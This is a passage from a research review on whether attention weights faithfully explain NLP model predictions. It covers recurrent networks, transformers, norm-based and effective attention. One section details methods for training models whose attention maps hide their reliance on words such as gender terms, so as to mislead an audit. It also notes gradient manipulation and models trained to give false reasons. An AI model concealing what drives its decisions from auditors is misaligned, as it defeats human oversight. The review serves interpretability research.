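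This objection is stronger against the search than against the shuffling. The search selects weights that barely change the output, so it may find combinations that no network would ever compute. Shuffling doesn't select weights this way. Detaching the weights may also disrupt the network, but disruption should make the output change more, so it can't explain why the output hardly changed.

The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. A typical IMDB review has 179 hidden states, which the network reduces to a single number, and many different weightings can produce the same number. Finding a second weighting therefore doesn't make the first one false. This is correct, since the network did compute its output with most of the weight on "waste". But people usually also infer from a heat map that the output would have been different if the weight had been elsewhere,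 and the shuffling test shows that this inference is wrong for the review in the example.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's third objection is that some tasks don't need attention. If a network does equally well without learned attention weights, those weights can be arbitrary, and experiments on that task are a poor test of attention in general.

### Uniform weights, random seeds and a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter developed these objections into four tests, using the same kind of LSTM and six of the original datasets. The first test compares the F1 scores of a normal network and one that gives every hidden state the same weight during training and testing. F1 combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

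| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the last two tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded them from their other tests. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the excluded tasks, classifying newsgroup posts, had shown by far the weakest agreement between attention and the gradient among the classification tasks.

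This test may exclude too much, however, because a network trained with uniform weights can adapt to them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that training with uniform weights lowered accuracy on IMDB by only 0.8 points, while switching a normally trained network to uniform weights lowered it by 6.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, made the same switch in a trained network on the newsgroup posts and found that F1 fell by 9.8 points. A network can therefore rely on attention for a task that another network could learn without it.

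In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies by chance by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks produced similar weights on SST but widely different weights on records without diabetes, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those records. But this variation should worry anyone who wants to learn from a heat map why a record was classified as negative, because either the networks reached the same conclusion in different ways or the weights don't show how they reached it.

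The third test answers the first objection directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to imitate the original network's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original attention. For each text, training minimized

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. On IMDB, a network trained only to imitate the predictions (λ = 0) had an average JSD of 0.04 from the original attention, and its predictions differed from the original ones by 0.011 on average. With λ at 0.001, the JSD rose to 0.62, close to the maximum, but the average difference in predictions rose only to 0.022. F1 was practically the same in both networks, at 0.906 and 0.905.

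So networks with very different attention and nearly the same predictions exist, at least for IMDB. On diabetes, a similar increase in JSD lowered F1 from 0.779 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but less easy than it had seemed from the separate search for each text. For example, in a positive review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search had moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

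The trained adversary shows that the same predictions can come with very different attention heat maps. It doesn't refute the claim that the original network's attention explains its predictions, because the adversary has different parameters and may store information in different hidden states. Other researchers later trained models to put less attention on chosen words.

### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

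For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter removed the LSTM and trained a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. They then imposed attention weights from different sources on it. Weights that identify informative words should help the network. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
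| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks. On SST, the simple network performed worse with them than a program that always answers "positive", which would score about 0.67.

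Anemia is the exception, since the adversarial weights did as well there as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the records contain a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid, and that the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original in this task. The difference was small, though, with an average JSD of 0.58 for anemia and 0.62 to 0.65 for the other tasks.

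These results show that the learned weights aren't arbitrary, but not that they're faithful, because the test measures how useful the highlighted words are to a different model. An LSTM could give most of its attention to "waste", a word that would help any classifier of reviews, and still base its prediction on information spread over the other hidden states. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the weights capture a kind of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

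In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account from attention. They therefore disagreed with "Attention is not Explanation" less than the titles suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement was over whether a plausible account counts as an explanation.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

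Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a narrower question: whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the final layer. They did not examine how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted ratings on five- or ten-point scales.

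Their main network attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. The test used the sentence weights. Removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly when the two weights were almost equal. But in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision. In another 8 to 12%, only removing the sentence with the largest weight changed it.

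The top sentence mattered surprisingly little, given that the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, but this isn't strong evidence against attention as an explanation. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, so removing one that attention correctly identified as important may change nothing.

Serrano and Smith's next experiment avoids this problem by comparing rankings. They removed the highest-ranked items one by one until the decision changed, and counted the removals. A ranking that changes the decision with fewer removals is better at finding what the decision depends on. Attention did better than a random order but usually worse than a ranking by gradient, which here measures how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight. In all 16 networks in which an encoder mixes information between neighbouring items, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in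 at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

In 14 of the 24 networks, however, attention's top item changed the decision more often than the gradient ranking's top item did. Attention is therefore reasonably good at picking out one important item, but weak at identifying the whole set that a decision depends on.

The encoder again made a large difference. In recurrent networks that attend to all the words at once, the decision often changed only after a large fraction of the words was removed. The fraction was smaller when each hidden state included only a word's close neighbours, and smaller still without any encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging model, although the two tests are quite different.

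In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) found more support for attention with another test of hidden states. They grouped the states by attention rank across a whole test set and estimated how much information each group held about the model's output. In an LSTM with the type of attention used in most of the 2019 experiments, higher-ranked groups tended to be more informative, even after adversarial training. The order became unreliable when the weights were close together. Because the method pools many texts, it shows only that attention is informative on average, which isn't enough to explain a single prediction.

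### When the weights make a difference

Tutek and Šnajder examined why an LSTM's predictions change so little under such large changes in attention. They gave all the attention weight to one hidden state at a time and recorded the prediction. In an example from SST, nearly every word's hidden state, even a neutral word's, gave almost the same prediction by itself as the whole sentence did. If all the states lead to the same prediction, changing their weights hardly affects it. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89.

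They then added a penalty during training that kept each hidden state close to its own word's input vector. On IMDB, this lowered F1 only from 88.3 to 87.1. But the drop from replacing the learned weights with uniform ones grew from 10.0 to 56.2 points, and the drop from shuffling them grew from 13.4 to 43.3. Both networks used the same type of attention layer, so the weights became important because the hidden states changed. The change removes the main reason to doubt that a weight on a hidden state refers to the word at that position, though sensitivity to the weights doesn't prove faithfulness.

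The 13.4-point loss in the unmodified network also affects how to interpret the shuffling test. The median change per text can be small even when many answers are wrong, since shuffling can leave most confident predictions alone and overturn the less certain ones.

The task matters as well as the encoder. Vashishth and colleagues argue that when a model classifies a single text, the attention layer works as a gate that scales each hidden state rather than comparing two things. In question answering, translation and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the weights also depend on a second text or on the words produced so far. On these tasks, networks whose attention weights were kept uniform throughout training did far worse. On SNLI, a collection of inference problems, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among the three answers.

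Shuffling the attention weights after training showed a similar contrast. In a sample of IMDB reviews, the network was right 91% of the time with its own weights and 84% with shuffled ones. In a sample of simple questions about short stories, the figures were 98% and 24%. A prompt that combines a question with evidence and distractors is more like the story questions than the reviews, so the finding that attention hardly matters in sentiment classification shouldn't be applied to it.

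The network needs its attention weights for these question-answering tasks, but the weights don't rank the words as the gradient does. Jain and Wallace's correlations between the two were low here too, at 0.20 for the CNN articles and 0.17 to 0.30 for the story questions.

### Similar tests on transformers

A transformer also mixes information between words in every layer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) repeated the correlation test on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the prediction should depend on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention the word received, averaged over heads. The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

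| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention combined over layers | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Only the first layer's attention, which is computed before information from different words is mixed, corresponded well to the words' importance. The second row uses attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each route back to the input and sums the products over all routes. It also gives each position a fixed share for the content it carries forward from the layer below. On this task, rollout recovered much of the correspondence that was lost after the first layer.

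The improvement was much smaller in a larger pretrained model, DistilBERT, which is a compressed version of BERT. In a sentiment classification test on only 100 sentences, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.1 for attention in single layers and at most 0.13 for rollout.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues ran a broader version of this test on DistilBERT, with five datasets and five newer measures of word importance. Rollout agreed only weakly with all five measures (Kendall's τ between 0.05 and 0.27). Among those five, measures based on different principles also agreed weakly with one another (0.00 to 0.29), while closely related ones agreed more (0.39 to 0.60).

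This result undermines the test more than attention. If established measures disagree about which words matter, low agreement with them can't show that attention in particular is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention. The original test was more convincing for recurrent networks, where the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other fairly well.

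Removal tests check whether the words given the most attention affect the model's prediction. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) put a single attention layer on top of several encoders, including BERT. They deleted words from the input, highest attention first, until the predicted class changed. On average, they had to delete 59% of the words with BERT, 56% with an LSTM and 41% with an encoder that processes each word separately. When they ranked words by attention multiplied by its gradient, the last figure fell to 17%, but BERT's fell only to 52%. Because the attention layer was added on top of BERT, the experiment doesn't directly measure the faithfulness of BERT's own heads.

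Experiments that altered attention heads inside transformers gave mixed results. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights in several layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, performance fell substantially, even when classifying single texts. Shuffling is more disruptive in a transformer than in an LSTM because it scrambles how every word's representation forms, not just a final average.

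Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tried a less drastic replacement. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used this fixed pattern for every input, so the weights no longer depended on the text. They tested this in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa. With all heads fixed, scores on six tasks fell by only 8% on average, and fixing half of the heads made little difference. In about 90% of the fixed patterns, words attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours.

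The effect varied widely between tasks. In the smaller RoBERTa, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Models that performed better to begin with also lost more, which suggests that they relied more on attention that depends on the input.

Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations based on attention may not be crucial to these models' success. Where a fixed pattern works equally well, a heat map for a particular text reveals little about why the model got it right. But they trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, and it could adapt to the fixed patterns much as an LSTM can adapt to uniform weights. Their tasks also rarely require a model to find one relevant statement at an unpredictable position. A head with a fixed pattern could not do that, so the 8% average is weak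 evidence about tasks such as finding the river's code among rival statements.

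## Models trained to hide what they rely on

Anyone who controls a model's training can train it to have a misleading attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown, by training an adversary, that two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) aimed more specifically to train a model that keeps using certain words while its attention weights suggest that it ignores them.

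A model trained to hide what it relies on could mislead an audit. Suppose a regulator asks whether a company's model relies on gender when it classifies people by occupation. The company answers with an attention map that shows almost no weight on "Ms." or "she", and the regulator may wrongly conclude that gender plays no part.

### A penalty on attention

Pruthi and colleagues first list the words whose use they want to hide. During training, they add a penalty to the usual loss, which measures the errors on the task:

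$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} - \lambda \log(1-m)$$

Here *m* is the share of attention on the listed words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 3.2 if the listed words get 96% of the attention, 0.69 if they get half and 0.01 if they get 1%. Guessing at random between two classes also gives a task loss of 0.69. The penalty depends only on the attention weights, so a network can avoid it without relying less on the listed words.

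BERT has 12 heads in each layer, each with its own attention mass *m*ₕ on the listed words. Pruthi and colleagues tried one penalty on the mean over heads and another on the head with the largest mass:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\lambda}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\log(1-m_h) \qquad R_{\text{max}} = -\lambda\log\left(1-\max_h m_h\right)$$

If one head gives the listed words 90% of its attention and the other 11 give them none, the mean penalty with λ at 1 is 0.19, while the maximum penalty is 2.30. The maximum penalty therefore also discourages attention that an auditor could find by inspecting the heads one by one.

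The penalty applies only to the last of BERT's 12 layers, and only to attention from the classification token, a special token at the start of the text whose final vector BERT uses for its prediction. This is narrower than these formulas might suggest. Pruthi and colleagues explained the restriction to Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), who repeated the experiments for *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*.

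### Four tasks that need the listed words

The experiment works only if the model needs the listed words. Pruthi and colleagues chose or built four two-class tasks with this in mind:

- The occupation task is to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Over 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers strengthened the link with gender by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians.
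- The gender task uses Wikipedia biographies that the researchers labelled by their pronouns alone, so the pronouns determine the right answer.
- The review task is to classify a movie review as positive or negative when an unrelated Wikipedia sentence follows it. The whole review is on the list.
- The letter task is to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school admitted the applicant. The listed words give the applicant's rank and percentile.

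To check that the words mattered, they also trained models on texts with the listed words removed or made neutral. The table shows BERT's accuracy and its largest attention mass on the listed words, with the maximum penalty and λ = 1.

| Task | Accuracy without listed words | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention mass, no penalty | Attention mass, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
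| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | under 0.0001% |
| Review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2% | under 0.001% |
| Letter | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 28.9% | under 0.01% |

If a model trained with the penalty scores clearly higher than one trained without the listed words, it must still be using those words. The evidence is weakest for the occupation task, where the listed words add only about 2 points. Habacker and colleagues point out that a model could also infer gender from words not on the list, such as the name "Mark". But the model trained on neutral pronouns could use the same substitutes and still scored lower, so those substitutes can't fully explain the result.

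### The review and the Wikipedia sentence

The review task has no such substitutes. One input is a review praising a film's action, acting and dialogue, followed by a distractor sentence identifying Helen Reddy as an Australian singer, actress and activist. The distractor contains nothing about the film, so BERT can only guess without the review.

With the penalty, BERT still classified 90.2% of the reviews correctly, but every head in the last layer gave the review at most a negligible share of the classification token's attention. Nearly all the weight was on the Wikipedia sentence or on BERT's special tokens. Someone using a map of these weights to check whether irrelevant text had misled the model would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the Wikipedia sentence and ignored the review.

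Pruthi and colleagues don't show how BERT gets the information it needs, but they rule out one route. They blocked attention between the review and the Wikipedia sentence at every layer, so the review's content could not spread into the Wikipedia sentence's words. Only the classification token could attend to both. The penalty covers only the last layer, so the token most likely picked up the review's content in the first 11 layers and carried it forward in its representation, though nobody tested this by blocking those earlier connections. If this explanation is right, attention maps of the earlier layers might have revealed the model's reliance on the review.

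Habacker and colleagues confirmed the result with the original code, averaging over five random seeds. BERT's accuracy on the review task was 91.8% both with and without the maximum penalty. In their own implementation of BERT, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 86.0%, possibly because of small differences in the training settings. The same implementation reached only 52.8% without the review. Training can therefore reliably hide a model's reliance on the review, but it may lower accuracy.

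### How simpler networks avoid the penalty

Pruthi and colleagues also trained both an LSTM with one attention layer and a simpler network that takes a weighted average of the word vectors. On the gender task, both models kept an accuracy of at least 99% while their attention mass on the pronouns fell below 1%. To find out how the models stayed accurate, the researchers set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero after training.

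The LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. It had already passed the information about the pronouns to the hidden states of neighbouring words, so attention could pick it up there without any weight on the pronouns. The same mixing of information between words made attention weights hard to interpret in the 2019 experiments, but here the model learned to rely on it during training.

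The simple network fell to about 50%, so it had depended on the tiny weights that remained. It compensated by making the pronouns' vectors much longer. For example, a weight of 0.008 on a vector 50 times the usual length contributes as much as a weight of 0.4 on a vector of the usual length.

Both networks did much worse on the review task. With λ at 1, the simple network's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing, and the LSTM's fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. The LSTM still hid some of its reliance on the review, since it beat guessing by 12 points with only 0.07% of its attention there. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that these networks were too small, but Habacker and colleagues made the word vectors up to four times as long and found that this didn't prevent the loss. They suggest instead that listing the entire review leaves no other informative words to use. The simple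 network is further limited because it scores each word in isolation, so a word that appears in both the review and the Wikipedia sentence gets the same weight in both.

The networks also learned workarounds in tasks that seem to need precise attention. In one, the network had to output a sequence of up to 32 symbols in reverse order, so each output depended on a known input symbol. The penalty reduced attention to the required symbols from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Accuracy was 88.1% with uniform attention and 84.1% with no attention, so the penalized network still benefited from attention in some way.

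Some of the resulting maps pointed one or two positions away from the required symbol, and others put all the weight on the first hidden state. The pattern varied with the random starting values, so an auditor could not correct the maps with one fixed shift. Hiding reduced performance more in English-to-German translation. The penalty cut attention to the corresponding English words from 20.6% to 1.1% but lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 20.6.

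### What readers concluded from the maps

Pruthi and colleagues then tested whether manipulated attention maps deceive people. Three graduate students read biographies alongside an LSTM's predictions, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. For each of three kinds of attention, they saw 50 examples and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

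| Attention shown | Predictions judged influenced by gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| With the penalty | 0% | 2.67 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models had an accuracy of about 96%, which the researchers take as a sign that the models relied on gender. Adversarial training usually moved the attention weight to a single uninformative word, which the students did not find convincing. The penalty left words such as "medicine" highlighted, so its attention maps looked like reasonable explanations. These maps are a real example of the plausible but unfaithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg feared most.

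The study is very small. Each rating is an average of three answers, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one student. The students agreed almost perfectly about gender, perhaps because they only checked whether a word such as "Ms." was highlighted. The study didn't test which individual predictions would have changed with the person's gender, so the 66% can't be compared with a true figure. Habacker and colleagues chose not to repeat the study because of its sample size.

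*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports another small study that did include such a comparison. The models classified online comments as toxic or not, and annotators used several kinds of explanation to rate how much each of 48 predictions relied on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with how much the prediction changed when they replaced the racial group named in the comment with another. The correlation was 0.40 for attention maps and 0.43 for the best method, word removal. Attention maps can therefore help people find a model's real biases, even though the annotators rated them the hardest to interpret.

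### Deliberate hiding and ordinary training

The penalty experiments show that a model can be deliberately trained to have misleading attention, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. Without the penalty, training doesn't reward a network for moving attention away from the words it uses. In the original experiments, at least one head in the BERT model trained without the penalty put 96.2% of its attention on the review.

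Averages over heads were much less dependable, however. When Habacker and colleagues reran the original code without the penalty, the mean attention mass on the review was only 17.4%, although accuracy was 91.8%. The original study had reported 59.0%, and Habacker and colleagues' own implementation gave 68.7%. The review makes up about 45% of the text, so an attention map showing 17.4% would have understated its importance even though nobody had tried to hide it.

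*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a related problem in small transformers trained normally to continue strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, a closing bracket has to match the "(", because it is the last bracket still open. An intuitive attention map would highlight that bracket, but the maps of many networks with at least 97% accuracy did not. Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with uniform attention if the effects of each matched pair of brackets cancel out. Ordinary training can therefore produce uninformative maps, at least on this artificial task, but these maps don't systematically hide the evidence as those of the penalized models do.

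### Later tests with other explanations

Wang and colleagues swapped the racial group mentioned in texts given to language classifiers. They then measured how well the importance each explanation method gave to the words for that group predicted the change in the classifier's output. In BERT, attention had a correlation of 0.62, the same as word removal. In Qwen3-4B, a much newer model, the correlation was only 0.14 for attention, compared with 0.27 for word removal and 0.32 for the best gradient method. Attention was thus a poor guide to bias in the newer model, even though nobody had trained that model to hide anything. Word removal has an advantage in this comparison because it resembles the swap used to judge the methods.

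They also trained BERT with penalties on the importance of words for social groups, measured by attention or another method. They wanted to reduce bias, not to conceal it, and chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on both fairness and accuracy. Penalizing attention reduced several measures of bias, but attention then became much worse at revealing the bias that remained, while word removal and most of the better gradient methods still detected it. After such training, low attention to a sensitive word could therefore mean either that the model has stopped using the word or that it uses the word by another route. The experiments covered only BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't show how easily a newer language model could learn to hide its reliance.

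A developer who wants to deceive can manipulate gradients as well as attention. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a model with a second network that dominates the gradients but leaves the predictions unchanged. The merged model's gradients could then highlight irrelevant words such as "the".

The closest parallel in more recent language models is a test of false verbal explanations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. They trained a third of the copies to justify their decisions with facts that the rule did not use. Another AI system was given ten of each copy's decisions and had to predict its other decisions. When explanations were misleading or absent, information from gradients raised the system's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points,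 while several other ways of reading the model's internals gave no reliable benefit. The main comparison did not include attention maps. The copies that gave false reasons were not trained to disguise their gradients, so this modest gain might disappear if a developer manipulated both the explanations and the gradients.

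## What an attention weight leaves out: size, sign and redundancy

An attention map can mislead even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. An attention weight is only one factor in a head's output, and that output is only one step in a computation across many layers.

### The length of the value vectors

A head's output matrix can transform each value vector before the weighted sum instead of after it without changing the result, so the head's write is

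$$\text{write} = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_n f_n$$

where *f* is a token's value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of *af* instead of by *a* alone. A token with weight 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. A token with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much, but a heat map shows it as four times less important.

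They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths averaged 22% of the mean length. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The analysis most changed the interpretation of BERT's special tokens, which include the separators that mark where each paragraph ends. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separators receive very large attention weights, yet changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators contribute little because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. The separators therefore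 work much like the start marker that acts as an attention sink in newer models.

BERT also limits the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its rarity (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weight. A model can therefore give a word little influence without giving it a small attention weight, so high attention to inserted text doesn't by itself show that the text had much effect.

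Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution and compared these choices with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for contributions. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the model need not use the same alignments as people.

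The length of a contribution doesn't show its direction. Two long contributions can cancel each other, and a long one can be irrelevant to the choice between Berlin and Munich.

### Different weights, same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues ask whether a head's output determines its attention weights. They call the weights identifiable if no other weights would produce the same output from the same value vectors.

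Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1, and a head gives them the weights 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The output is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Adding any number *t* to the first and third weights and subtracting 2*t* from the second changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights.

| Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 0 | Weight on value −1 | Output |
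|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The second token is almost invisible in one of these heat maps and dominates another.

For any long enough input, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. Each value vector in a BERT head has 64 numbers, so keeping the output the same imposes at most 64 equations on the weights. The output matrix can't add any, since it only transforms those 64 numbers. The weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more equation. An input of 128 tokens has 128 weights, which leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The weights must also stay positive, and they do if the change is small enough, because softmax makes them all positive to begin with. With 32,000 tokens, the same head would have at least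 31,935 free directions.

The number of free directions doesn't show how far the weights can move. In the example, the second weight can range from 0 to 0.70. If the weights were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it could only range from 0 to 0.03. Sharply focused attention often leaves less room for alternatives, but not always. If the middle token had the weight of 0.98, the head could move almost all of that weight to the other two tokens in equal parts, because the middle token's value is the average of theirs.

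### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They find this part by projecting the weights onto the directions that leave the output unchanged. All three weightings in the table have the same effective attention of 0.15, 0 and −0.15. It gives the same output of 0.30, but its entries sum to 0 and one is negative, so they are no longer shares of attention.

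Brunner and colleagues measured how much this changes BERT's attention by correlating raw with effective attention. The two were identical for passages of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as passages grew from 64 to 128 tokens. In effective attention, the middle layers' peak on separators disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. In one head, removing the weight on special tokens revealed a link between "make" and "them", which are 48 positions apart and concern the same group of people. The researchers warn against concluding much from this single case.

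Effective attention only partly corrects for size. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, it usually leaves attention weights unchanged in passages shorter than 64 tokens, so it would still show a heavily attended separator as important there even if the separator's vector were very small. Their own measure corrects for vector size in passages of any length.

### Which weights a head can produce

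Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights, but not how it computes them. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that many of the alternative weightings may be impossible for any head to produce. In a standard head, the matching scores come from queries and keys of 64 numbers each. For 128 tokens, the scores form a table with 128 rows, of which at most 64 can be linearly independent.

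To test whether this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on movie reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left the head's output unchanged. The head could not have produced any of these sets, because each would have required a score table whose rows were all independent. But the researchers chose the alternatives at random, and random tables almost always have independent rows. The experiment therefore shows that the head cannot produce typical alternatives, but it does not rule out every alternative. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested.

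Counting dimensions strengthens the objection. If the keys and values stay fixed, a token can change its attention weights only through its query. The query has 64 numbers and the head's output has 64 degrees of freedom, so in general no continuous range of queries gives the same output. The free directions still matter when a researcher edits the weights by hand, because those edits don't have to come from a query.

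Bhardwaj and colleagues also built heads with value vectors of 512 numbers instead of 64. In tests on movie reviews, this made the weights unique for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy did not fall on ten text classification tasks, though the wider heads also have more parameters.

### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to keep the benefits of effective attention while restoring weights that readers can interpret as shares. Their efficient attention removes only changes that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. In the three-token example, it gives all three rows of the table the same weights, 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, which sum to 1 apart from rounding.

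Efficient attention can contain negative weights, although Naim and Asher also offer a proof that it cannot. In the same example, the original weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the efficient attention weights are 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still sum to 1 and give the correct output, but the negative weight means they are not a probability distribution. The second token's weight also rises from 1% to 33%, so efficient attention can distort a sharply focused attention map.

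Their experiments don't reveal this problem. They replaced the weights in models with a single attention layer on top of an encoder, like those in the 2019 dispute, and the predictions barely changed. The algebra guarantees that result whether or not some weights are negative. They did not test efficient attention on full transformers.

Even without such a correction, redundancy doesn't make the original weights a false account, because the head did use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave this reason in the 2019 dispute.

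### Attention to words that count against the prediction

Attention weights are always positive, so they don't show whether a token raises or lowers the score of the model's answer. One restaurant review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", and the model classifies it as negative. A heat map of the weights can highlight both phrases, though only the second supports the prediction.

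Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, their test takes the word or image region that an explanation ranks highest, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence:

$$\Delta C = p(\text{prediction} \mid \text{full input}) - p(\text{prediction} \mid \text{input without the top item})$$

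If the explanation gives the item a positive weight, removing it should lower the model's confidence, which makes Δ*C* positive. If confidence instead rises from 0.70 to 0.80, Δ*C* is −0.10 and the explanation fails the test on that input. An explanation can also give an item a negative weight, in which case it fails if removing the item lowers confidence. The researchers averaged over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting its attention to zero and replacing it with a blank token.

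They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets. The simpler models had one attention layer on top of an encoder, and the two transformers answered questions about images. The table shows how often each method failed.

| Explanation | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
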